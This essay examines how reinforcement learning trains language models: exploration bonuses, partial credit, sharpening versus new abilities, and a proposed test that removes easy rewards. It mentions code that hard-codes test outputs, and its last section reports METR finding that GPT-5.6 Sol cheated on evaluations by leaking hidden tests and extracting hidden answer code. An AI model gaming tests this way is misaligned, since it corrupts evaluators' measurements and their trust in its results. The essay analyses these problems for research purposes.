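An obvious remedy is to encourage the model to try different things by adding an entropy bonus, which rewards it for being less predictable. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its entropy measures how evenly it spreads probability over the possible next tokens.

In Qu and colleagues' test, ordinary training on the hard problems produced a reward on only about 6% of them, and adding an entropy bonus left the share of solvable problems about the same. Entropy rose sharply early in training, and the model didn't recover. Scattered random tokens are probably no better at producing a long, coherent solution than random actions are at completing the ten-cell row.

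Qu and colleagues also tried giving rare successes more influence. GRPO normally limits how much one update can reinforce a token. With a limit of 20%, for example, an update stops reinforcing a token that starts at 1% probability once its probability reaches 1.2%. Raising the limit also increased entropy without solving more of the hard problems. They suggest that single updates made the model less confident in its usual tokens without making the rare solution likely.

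A third option is to train directly for pass@k, so that a group gets credit if any of its attempts succeeds. If one of eight attempts is correct and k is 4, each wrong attempt gets 43% as much credit as the correct one under the formula that Qu and colleagues used. This keeps the model from concentrating on a single approach to problems it can sometimes solve. But if all eight fail, they all still get zero. In the experiments, raising k steadily worsened results on the hard problems.

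A novelty bonus can give a training signal even when every attempt fails. If seven wrong attempts use the same approach and the eighth gets a bonus of 0.1 for trying another, the eighth has an advantage of 0.0875. Training will make that approach more likely even though it produced a wrong answer. This could help if the model needs to abandon its usual approach, but the bonus doesn't indicate which new approach is better.

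Even a small bonus of this kind can have a large effect, because many versions of GRPO divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In a group with no correct answers, a bonus of 0.1 for one attempt then has the same effect as a reward of 1 for the only correct attempt in another group. Making the bonus smaller doesn't change this, so a designer would have to add the bonus after the division or change how scores are scaled.

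Qu and colleagues found evidence against using entropy bonuses, looser limits or training for pass@k on very hard problems. They didn't test a bonus for whole solutions that differ from one another, such as the count-based bonus in *Count Counts*, so this approach may work better.

### Starting from part of a human solution

Qu and colleagues' own method, POPE (privileged on-policy exploration), gives the model the beginning of a human solution and asks it to continue. For each hard problem, they tested openings of several lengths and chose the shortest that let the model solve the problem at least once before training. If none did, they used a randomly chosen opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. They trained the model on equal numbers of problems with and without these openings. They rewarded it for correct answers and never trained it to reproduce the human text.

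The ten-cell row shows why this can help. A uniformly random agent completes the row in 1 of 1,024 attempts from the first cell, but in 1 of 32 from the sixth. Once it has learned to finish from the sixth cell, it only has to reach that cell from the first, which also happens in 1 of 32 attempts.

A language model might learn to finish a human's solution without learning to start its own. Qu and colleagues think the skill carries over to problems without a human opening because the model often revisits earlier steps, including those in the opening, so it practises from positions it could reach by itself. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to the opening. As they had predicted, it then did better on problems with an opening and worse on problems without one.

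The table shows the results of POPE, followed by two methods that train the model to imitate solutions.

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, hard problems only | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| POPE, with 256 easy problems | 14.3% | 38.9% | 38.1% |
| POPE, with 1,000 easy problems | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Imitating full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 24.5% |
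| Imitating human openings with the model's own successful endings | 5.1% | 24.5% | 30.1% |

POPE helped most when the training mixture included many easy problems. With 1,000 of them, it raised accuracy on the hard problems from 2.2% to 14.0%. Without easy problems, it raised accuracy only from 13.6% to 15.5%, though pass@16 rose by almost ten points. The model trained with POPE and 1,000 easy problems was 3.4 points more accurate on HMMT than the one trained on the same mixture without POPE, but the two were almost equal on AIME. Training the model to imitate full human solutions made it worse on both competitions than it was at the start, perhaps because the style of those solutions is very different from the model's own reasoning.

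This help comes from outside the learner. People wrote the solutions, and the researchers chose where the model should start, just as a teacher might start the ten-cell agent further along the row. The gains therefore don't count as self-development, even though the model wrote the rest of each solution.

Go-Explore also starts its agents partway through a task, but from places they have already reached. A language model could likewise restart from its own partial solutions, but if it has never solved the problem, it has no evidence about which ones are promising. One attempted workaround is to have the model write its own simpler problems and practise on them first.

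POPE may also fail if a problem requires knowledge that the model doesn't have. Qu and colleagues expect such problems to need more direct teaching. They tested POPE on only one small model, so how much it would help larger ones is unclear.

### Partial credit as an easy reward

Partial credit is closer to the choice between Take and Advance than a mixture of problems is, because it puts the easy and hard rewards in the same task instead of different ones. Shang and colleagues tested partial credit by adding two writing constraints to each of 4,000 ordinary prompts. One pair of constraints required the response to start with a verb and each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet.

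Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO under two scoring rules. One gave 0.5 for each of two constraints the response satisfied, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and nothing otherwise. When the model was initially much more likely to satisfy one constraint than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while all-or-nothing scoring could lead it to learn both. When the two constraints began about equally likely to be satisfied, both scoring rules tended to work well. They found similar results with two other small models.

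The theorem about mediocre outputs suggests this, because a response that satisfies only the easier constraint earns 0.5 and is at first far more common than a fully correct one.

All-or-nothing scoring was risky, however. In the same experiments, the model learned both constraints in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. If designers cared equally about each constraint, the two scoring rules might be about equally good on average, because learning one constraint every time is worth the same as learning both half the time. All-or-nothing scoring is clearly better only if a response must satisfy both constraints to be useful.

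The outcome depends on luck because the model must produce some fully correct responses before it can learn from them. Shang and colleagues had the model write 96 responses to each prompt. If 0.1% of its responses are fully correct, a group of 96 has a 9% chance of containing at least one, compared with 0.8% for a group of eight.

The paper's appendix also gives two counterexamples in which partial credit worked even though the model was much more likely to satisfy one constraint than the other at the start. One pair of constraints required the response to use every standard punctuation mark and mention at least seven names from a list. The other required it to start with a verb and count from 10 to 50 while printing only multiples of 7. With partial credit, the model learned both constraints in each pair at similar rates. With all-or-nothing scoring, it learned both constraints in one pair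 and failed to learn them in the other. Shang and colleagues say such failures often happen when the model almost never satisfies both constraints at the start.

A large difference in starting difficulty is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't determine the result. The researchers tried several pairs for each model and reported those they considered representative, so it is hard to tell how often partial credit causes this problem.

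### Tests that a wrong answer can pass

An automatic check can also create an easy reward by accident. Shang and colleagues point out that unit tests for code are always incomplete, and that checks on mathematics usually verify only the final answer, not the steps. For example, a program that is supposed to sort any list could pass its tests by storing the right outputs for the few lists they contain, even if it couldn't sort any other list.

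This differs from the ten cells because the shortcut earns just as much as a real solution. Suppose the model writes the shortcut in 10% of its attempts and a real solution in 1%, each earning a reward of 1, and the rest fail. Under the softmax rule for independent outputs, the logit for the shortcut initially grows ten times as fast as the logit for the real solution. More exploration won't solve this, because any real solution the model finds earns no more than the shortcut.

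Better tests can make the real solution earn more than the shortcut again, but the scoring rule still matters. If the model earns a tenth of a point for each test passed and the shortcut passes six of ten, the shortcut earns 0.6. Shang and colleagues' theory implies that such a mediocre output can still slow learning, even though the real solution earns more. If only a program that passes every test earns a reward, the shortcut earns nothing, but the model may have no successes to learn from.

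A correct answer may also be weak evidence about the reasoning that came before it. According to *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), a model can write reasoning that is easy to check but has no effect on its final answer, or reasoning that affects the answer but leaves out key steps. In one of the paper's measures, a second model tries to predict the answer from the reasoning alone. The paper concludes that rewarding correct answers is not enough to produce reasoning that others can check and that affects the answer.

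### Does training add new abilities?

Training that raises accuracy may only make the model more reliable at things it could already do, which researchers often call sharpening. They test for this by giving the original model many more attempts and comparing its pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, with the trained model's.

Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to 0.01%. The average chance of solving a problem in one attempt (pass@1) rises from 16% to 45%, but the average chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128) falls from 96% to 51%.

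In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and tasks with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given more attempts, often tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. As training went on, the models solved more problems in one attempt (pass@1) but fewer within 256 attempts (pass@256).

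They also found that the original models could already produce the kinds of solution that the trained models used, and concluded that this training doesn't create fundamentally new reasoning. By contrast, models that learned from a stronger model's solutions, which are a form of outside help like POPE, could solve problems they couldn't solve before.

A model could find some answers by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check whether this had happened, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the original model had one for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. The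 samples are small, but guessing doesn't seem to explain most of the successes.

It is less clear that one success in hundreds of attempts should count as an ability. A uniformly random agent in the ten cells has a 63% chance of completing the row at least once in 1,024 attempts. Training it until it completes the row every time makes it earn about 18 times as much per step, but hardly changes its pass@k at very large k, so by that measure training has only sharpened it. Pass@k at large k is more useful for detecting what training has removed. An agent that has learned always to choose Take has a pass@k of zero for the hard reward at any k.

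*ProRL* (2025) argues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what language models can solve, and Qu and colleagues cite it as part of the evidence that careful design can reduce sharpening. But running the same training for longer may not be enough. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that one extended run suddenly got much worse at competitive programming. In other cases, progress levelled off while the model moved rapidly away from its reference model, an earlier copy that a penalty normally keeps it close to. The remedy was to update the reference model and restart the optimiser, which calculates each change to the network.

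Several papers from 2026 suggest that a model can gain new abilities by getting better at small steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that when a model improves at simple sub-tasks it can already solve, it can combine them into solutions it could not produce before. For example, suppose a solution needs 30 correct steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. It has only about a 2% chance of finding the full solution at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it has about a 21% chance of succeeding in a single attempt.

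Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, tested this more directly. They first trained a small network on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew exactly what it had seen. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, and the network learned to solve new problems that the original network rarely solved even with many more attempts. Repeatedly training the network on its own correct solutions helped at first, but the gains then levelled off.

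They found a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits. After training, it could find short solutions in 16 attempts that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024. It also applied the shortcuts it had learned to new variables and to a type of problem that had never required them in training. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than Yue and colleagues observed, at least on tasks with clear steps that the model can combine. But the effect depended on what the network had learned beforehand, and the starting model may have found a few of the short solutions before training.

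*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) describes the question as still open. Both sides may be partly right, since Yue and colleagues tested models after ordinary training on standard problems, while Abdulsalam and colleagues studied tasks where simple steps could combine into more efficient methods. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that ordinary training cannot effectively push a model past the limit of what it can solve, because the problems that most require new reasoning give no reward to learn from. It proposes a curriculum to solve this.

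Losing rare solutions also makes later learning harder. In the made-up example with two problems, training lowered the success rate on the harder one from 2% to 0.01%. The chance that a group of eight attempts contains a correct answer to it then falls from 15% to 0.08%. The model is more accurate overall, but it now needs nearly 200 times as many groups, on average, to get another chance to learn from the harder problem.

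## What does removing the easy reward reveal about development?

An agent that keeps choosing an easy reward may be unable to get the hard one, or it may be able to get it and prefer not to. A success rate doesn't show which explanation is right, even if it covers hundreds of attempts, as pass@k can. One way to tell is the removal test, in which an observer switches off the easy reward after training and measures what the agent can still obtain.

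### The procedure

1. Train the agent with both rewards available, and keep a record of how it got its experience.
2. Copy the trained agent and stop the copy from learning.
3. Switch off the easy reward. Leave everything else as it was, including the action that used to produce it.
4. Let the copy know that the easy reward has gone, without giving it any practice at getting the hard one.
5. Start it from the usual place, let it act for a fixed number of steps, and count the hard rewards it gets.
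6. Put three comparison agents through the same test.

| Comparison agent | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|
| Untrained | Whether an agent could get the hard reward by chance or from what it knew beforehand |
| Trained only on the easy reward | Whether any training in this environment would have been enough |
| Trained only on the hard reward | Whether the easy reward slowed the agent down or helped it |

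All the trained agents should have the same number of training steps. If the main agent gets more hard rewards than both the untrained agent and the one trained on the easy reward, it has learned something about the hard reward. If the agent trained only on the hard reward gets even more, the easy reward probably held the main agent back, as the guaranteed lever did in Norman and Clune's experiment.

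The test measures only ability, so the observer still needs the record from step 1 to judge whether a gain counts as self-development.

### Three agents in the ten-cell row

Suppose three agents plan their actions from what they know about the ten-cell row. The stuck agent has only chosen Take and knows nothing about the later cells. The skilled agent always advances. The impatient agent knows the whole row but has a discount factor of 0.5, so it prefers Take.

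An observer now sets the reward for Take to zero in every cell and tells the agents. Take still sends them back to the start. The stuck agent no longer knows of any reward, so it acts at random. The impatient agent starts to advance, because even a heavily discounted reward is greater than zero.

| Agent | Reward per step before removal | Reward per step after removal | Average hard rewards in a 1,000-step test |
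|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, acts at random | 0.055 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Stuck | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Impatient | 0.1 | 1 | 100 |
| Skilled | 1 | 1 | 100 |

Before the easy reward is removed, the stuck and impatient agents behave identically. Afterwards, the impatient agent earns about 200 times as much as the stuck agent, because it could already get the hard reward but was unwilling to, while the stuck agent could not get it.

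One hard reward would be poor evidence of skill, because an agent that acts at random has about a 38% chance of getting at least one in 1,000 steps. The row is also a weak test because it has only two actions, so an agent that avoids Take will complete it without knowing what is at the end. An observer could add a third action that returns the agent to the start and never gives a reward. An agent that only knew to avoid Take would then need about 2,000 steps on average to complete the row, while a skilled agent would still need ten.

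An agent that knows how to reach the hard reward may also not pursue it after the easy reward is removed. If each Advance carried a penalty of 0.02, the impatient agent would expect 0.04 in discounted penalties from always advancing and only 0.02 in discounted reward, so it would keep choosing Take even though Take now yields nothing. Raising the hard reward from 10 to 100 would make advancing worthwhile again. If an agent stays idle, an observer should therefore repeat the test with a larger hard reward before concluding that the agent lacks the skill.

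### Telling the agent that the reward has gone

The three agents could respond to the news because they plan. Many learners act on stored estimates instead of planning, and can't react to the removal unless they can learn.

Suppose a Q-learning agent also has a discount factor of 0.5 and has learned accurate estimates for the whole row. In the first cell, it estimates 0.2 for Take and 0.1 for Advance. If the observer freezes these estimates and removes the easy reward, the agent will choose Take forever and earn nothing, exactly like an agent that has never seen the later cells.

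The observer could first let the agent learn in the first cell, with Take as the only available action. The estimate for Take there soon drops below 0.1, so the agent advances when the test begins. But in the second cell its estimates are still 0.2 for Take and 0.1 for Advance. There it chooses Take, earns nothing and returns to the start, because it has learned only that the reward is gone from the first cell.

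van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, designed an experiment to measure this, based on tests that neuroscientists use with people and animals. LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation. An agent trains in an area with two goals, worth 4 and 2, until it has learned to head for the 4. The researchers then cut that goal's reward to 1. They start the agent next to the changed goal, behind a one-way passage, so it can discover the new reward but can't practise reaching the other goal. Finally, they let it train in the whole area. At regular intervals they pause its learning, start it about halfway between the goals and check how often it reaches the one worth 2.

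The score is

regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) × Δ,

where fᵢ is the share of successful runs at the ith check and Δ is the number of training steps between checks. An agent that heads for the right goal from the first check has a regret of zero. The table gives average regrets over ten runs on a small grid, in thousands of steps. For the middle column, the agents learned the changed task from scratch.

| Method | From scratch | After earlier training |
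|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 68.3 | 39.5 |
| A version of Sarsa that passes rewards back over many steps | 30.1 | 14.9 |
| Learned model with full planning | 7.3 | 0 |
| The same, with irrelevant information that makes learning harder | 33.0 | 0 |
| Learned model, planning only for the current position | 10.3 | 1.7 |
| Model that predicts five steps ahead, assuming the agent's usual behaviour | 34.5 | 34.8 |

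Sarsa and the planner with irrelevant information learned from scratch at about the same speed. After earlier training, the planner adapted at once, while Sarsa needed thousands more steps. The five-step model got no benefit from its earlier training because its predictions were still based on how the agent had behaved when the changed goal was worth 4.

Large neural networks have trouble with this too. Van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero, which plans with a learned model and had set records on Atari games, on a simple task with a car on a hill. Its regret after earlier training was still 2,240 steps at its best setting, though this was well below Sarsa's 7,300.

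*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) turned the experiment into a pass-or-fail test. An agent passes if it comes close to the best possible return across the whole area while it is still learning only from the part that changed. PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn a model from camera images, both failed when controlling a simulated two-joint arm. In a smaller test on a grid, a Sarsa agent that kept going to the devalued goal earned more than two planning agents whose behaviour had changed. The planning agents mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing. Reward during the test can therefore be misleading unless the observer also checks where it came from.

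Wan and colleagues traced the arm's failures to how the programs store experience. A large store still contains examples of the old reward, which keep the model's predictions wrong. When the researchers cleared the store, the network learned the new reward but lost what it had learned about the rest of the area. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues deleted only old examples from situations close to the new ones (*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, 2023). This substantially improved adaptation in versions of both PlaNet and DreamerV2.

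In LoCA's first phase, researchers usually start the agent at random points all over the area, so unlike in the removal test, it doesn't have to leave one reward to discover the other. LoCA would still be a useful check to run alongside a removal test, because an agent that fails LoCA might also fail the removal test despite knowing the route to the hard reward.

### What else could make the result misleading?

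If the agent keeps learning after the easy reward is removed, it may find the hard reward only then, because even the stuck agent no longer gives up any reward by exploring. Suppose it needs 5,000 steps to discover and master the row, and the test lasts 100,000 steps. It will earn about 95% of the maximum, although it learned nothing about the hard reward while the easy one was available. The result would then measure exploration after the removal.

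Freezing a network's weights doesn't always stop an agent from learning. RL², the method that Norman and Clune tested with levers, adapts to each new set of levers through its memory, and a language model can learn from earlier attempts that are still in its context. So before each new attempt, the observer should erase anything the agent has learned during the test. The agent should keep what it stored during training, such as Go-Explore's archive of routes, because this is part of its ability.

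A skilled agent can also fail because its surroundings look different. If the easy reward is a coin and the observer removes it, a network trained on camera images receives an unfamiliar image and may steer badly for that reason alone. Rats also made many more errors when Honzik (1933), in *Maze Learning in Rats in the Absence of Specific Intra- and Extra-Maze Stimuli*, swapped parts of a maze they had already learned. The simplest precaution is to leave the coin where it is and make it worthless. If the appearance has to change, the observer can make the same visual change for a skilled agent while leaving all the rewards in place. Any drop in its performance must then come from the new appearance.

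Prior knowledge can be mistaken for development, especially in a language model trained on millions of solutions. The untrained comparison agent helps distinguish the two, but it needs many attempts. If it fails all 128 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. After 1,000 failures, the limit is about 0.3%.

The observer also has to avoid teaching the agent. Switching off Take halfway through training, as in the 2015 proposal that external reward might eventually stop, gives the agent a reason to explore that it would not otherwise have had, and whoever chooses the moment sets part of the curriculum. This might be a good way to train an agent, but any skill it gains afterwards is weaker evidence of self-development. The observer can avoid this problem by copying the agent every 10,000 steps, testing each copy without the easy reward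 and then deleting it. The original never experiences the removal, and the series of results shows roughly when the ability appeared.

### How quickly does the agent relearn?

An agent can score zero and still have learned something. In the ten-cell row, an agent that advances nine times and then takes gets no hard rewards when frozen, the same as an agent that takes from the start.

To tell them apart, the observer can add a second stage after the frozen test, in which the agent can learn and acts at random 10% of the time. The agent that was one action short will get its first hard reward after about 255 steps on average, compared with 2,046 for a fresh agent that acts entirely at random. An agent that still chooses Take whenever it isn't acting at random would need about 10¹³ steps, so a habit from training can also make an agent slower than a fresh one.

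van Seijen and colleagues calculate the benefit of earlier training as a ratio, which they call gain:

gain = regret from scratch / regret after earlier training.

In their grid, the gain was 1.7 for Q-learning, 6.0 for the model that planned only for the current position, and 0.99 for the five-step model. They warn that the starting estimates affect the result, so the agents being compared should start with the same estimates. For example, an agent with optimistic starting estimates would find the hard reward sooner from scratch, which would make its gain look smaller.

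Wan and colleagues point out that an agent may also relearn quickly because it represents what it sees well or explores well, and they stopped using the amount of retraining to measure how well an agent had adapted. In a removal test, the agent trained only on the easy reward has had as much time to get used to the environment as the main agent, so if the main agent relearns faster, general familiarity is a less likely explanation.

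### Rats that already knew the maze

Psychologists had to separate ability from behaviour long before machine learning existed. In a 1930 experiment on latent learning, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and one found food only from the eleventh day. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a figure from a psychology textbook, the third group did as well on the twelfth day as the rats that had always found food. Ormrod (2008) reports that it then outperformed them.

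Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the maze without food but had no reason to use this knowledge until food appeared. Because the rats ran the maze only once a day, they had found food just once before the run on the twelfth day, which left little opportunity to learn the whole route from that reward. The agents in the boxes experiment, which practised opening empty boxes before food arrived, are a rough counterpart in machine learning.

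Tolman and Honzik stopped giving another group food in the maze after ten days, and its errors rose. The rats had presumably lost their reason to hurry through the maze, rather than forgotten it overnight. An able agent might likewise stop working if the only reward left isn't worth the effort.

The interpretation is still disputed. Ormrod notes that even the unfed rats improved somewhat, so something other than food may have rewarded them. Robert Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and criticised the common claim that these experiments prove beyond doubt that animals can learn without reinforcement. He also rejects the claim that a mental map is the only possible explanation. Before the eleventh day, the rats knew far more than their behaviour showed, and this matters more for the removal test than what caused the learning.

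The experiment is weaker evidence about easy rewards because the unfed rats had no small, steady reward to give up, and the researchers put them in the maze every day. An agent that always chooses Take gets no such exposure to the later cells, so it has much less chance to learn about them without showing it in its behavior.

### What people do when the payment stops

Psychologists have also removed rewards to study motivation in people. Edward Deci (1971) had 24 students solve puzzles with plastic blocks in three sessions. In the second session only, he paid half of them a dollar for each puzzle they solved. During each session he left the room for eight minutes, and the students could continue with the puzzle, read magazines or do nothing.

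Between the first and third sessions, the paid students' average time on the puzzle during this break fell from 248 to 199 seconds, while the average for students who were never paid rose from 214 to 242 seconds. The experiment was small, and the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973) found a clearer effect in 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing. They promised some of the children a certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. One to two weeks later, they put drawing materials out during free play and offered no reward.

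| Group | Share of free time spent drawing |
|---|---|
| Expected a certificate | 8.6% |
| Received a certificate as a surprise | 18.1% |
| Received no certificate | 16.7% |

The researchers suggested that children who drew for a promised reward came to see drawing as something they did for the reward.

Researchers disputed for years how far this generalises. In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined the results of 96 experiments and concluded that rewards do not generally reduce intrinsic motivation. They found a reduction mainly when people expected a tangible reward just for doing a task. Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan answered in 1999 with an analysis of 128 experiments, in which rewards for completing a task lowered free-choice activity by 0.36 standard deviations on average, while praise raised it by 0.33. Cameron and Pierce, with Katherine Banko, replied in 2001 that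 the harm was limited to certain kinds of reward for interesting tasks, and that rewards could increase interest in dull ones. Both sides nevertheless find that a promised tangible reward can reduce later interest in an activity that people already enjoy.

These experiments measure what people choose to do, so they are poor tests of ability. A student who picks up a magazine still knows how to solve the puzzle. The students were also paid for the puzzle itself, whereas Take competes with the route to the hard reward. The experiments are still relevant to any learner with intrinsic motivation, because earlier rewards might change how willing the learner is to work once those rewards stop. In a removal test, lower willingness could look like a lack of skill.

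### Tests for robots and language models

*REAL-X* (Cartoni, Montella and colleagues, 2020) describes the REAL competition, which tests what a simulated robot arm has learned by itself. The arm first spends 15 million steps, or nearly 21 simulated hours, at a table with up to three objects and no tasks or rewards. It then faces 50 tasks it has never seen. In each one, it is shown a new arrangement of the objects and has 50 seconds to reproduce it. The arm can still learn during the tasks, but Cartoni and colleagues argue that the time is too short for this to help much. The first phase has 1,500 times as many steps as each task.

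Each object earns a score of 1 if it ends up exactly in place, and its score halves with every 5 centimetres of distance. An object that starts 5 centimetres from its target earns 0.5 even if the robot does nothing, so scores need to be compared with those of an untrained robot. Cartoni and colleagues report that their robots were the first to score above chance.

This comes close to the removal test, but the robot has no easy reward in the first phase to draw it away from practising. A designer could add a button that always gives a small reward, switch it off before the tasks, and measure how much worse the robot does than one that trained without a button.

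For language models, the nearest equivalent is to train on tasks that the starting model never solves. DELTA (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of artificial families of programming problems, including some on which the starting model has a pass@k of zero even with many attempts. On some of these, the reward stayed near zero through a long period of reinforcement learning, then rose abruptly until the model solved almost every problem. The models could also apply what they had learned to new problems in the same family and to new combinations of familiar skills, but they did much worse on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

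DELTA avoids one difficulty of the removal test, because a model that earns nothing for any answer has no easy reward to prefer. However, the researchers got the models started with partial credit, then withdrew it so that only complete solutions earned a reward. In effect, they gave the models an easy reward and removed it during training. The final tests are good evidence that these models gained a new ability, but the result is only partly self-development because the researchers decided when to change the reward. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' comparison, a trained model found solutions that its starting version rarely produced in 1,024 attempts. This is closer to self-development in this respect, because the reward rule stayed the same.

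None of these experiments has all the parts of the removal test: a steady easy reward during training, a harder reward that the agent must find by itself, and a test with learning frozen and the easy reward removed. It is unclear whether any published benchmark has them all.

Removing the easy reward once would also show only one gain. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) define an open-ended process as one that keeps producing things an observer considers novel, such as new goals. By that standard, an agent that learned to collect the 10 and then did so forever would have developed once and stopped. To test for continued development, an experimenter would need to add still harder rewards and also remove the 10 once the agent could collect it reliably.

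### When a model can cheat on the test

The difference between removing an easy reward and not counting it matters in current evaluations. METR (2026), which tests the abilities of AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model over 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon.

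GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Such shortcuts may take considerable skill, but like an easy reward, they can let the model succeed without doing the task.

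| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. Values as high as 270 hours are far outside the range its tasks can measure reliably, and excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

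Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure differs from removing the opportunity to cheat. In the ten-cell row, if an observer let the impatient agent take as usual and then crossed every Take off its record, the agent would score zero, the same as the stuck agent. Similarly, failing a model for cheating on a task doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly.

Suppose a model cheats successfully in 40% of its attempts at a task and solves the task honestly in 70% of the others. Its success rate is 42% if cheating counts as failure, 82% if it counts as success, and 70% if the cheating attempts are excluded. Without the opportunity to cheat, its rate could be anywhere from 42% to 82%, depending on how many of the cheating attempts would otherwise have succeeded. Excluding them gives the right rate only if the model is as likely to cheat on attempts it could complete honestly as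 on those it couldn't. If it cheats mainly when it can't solve the task honestly, 70% is too high.

METR thinks GPT-5.6 Sol is not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks, but it bases this on other benchmark results that OpenAI provided and on the long-term trend. A removal test would mean fixing the loopholes, telling the model which strategies are forbidden, and rerunning the same tasks with its memory cleared. METR believes the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the instructions alone might make some difference. The model could still find loopholes nobody had noticed, so the observer would have to check its successes as well as its failures.
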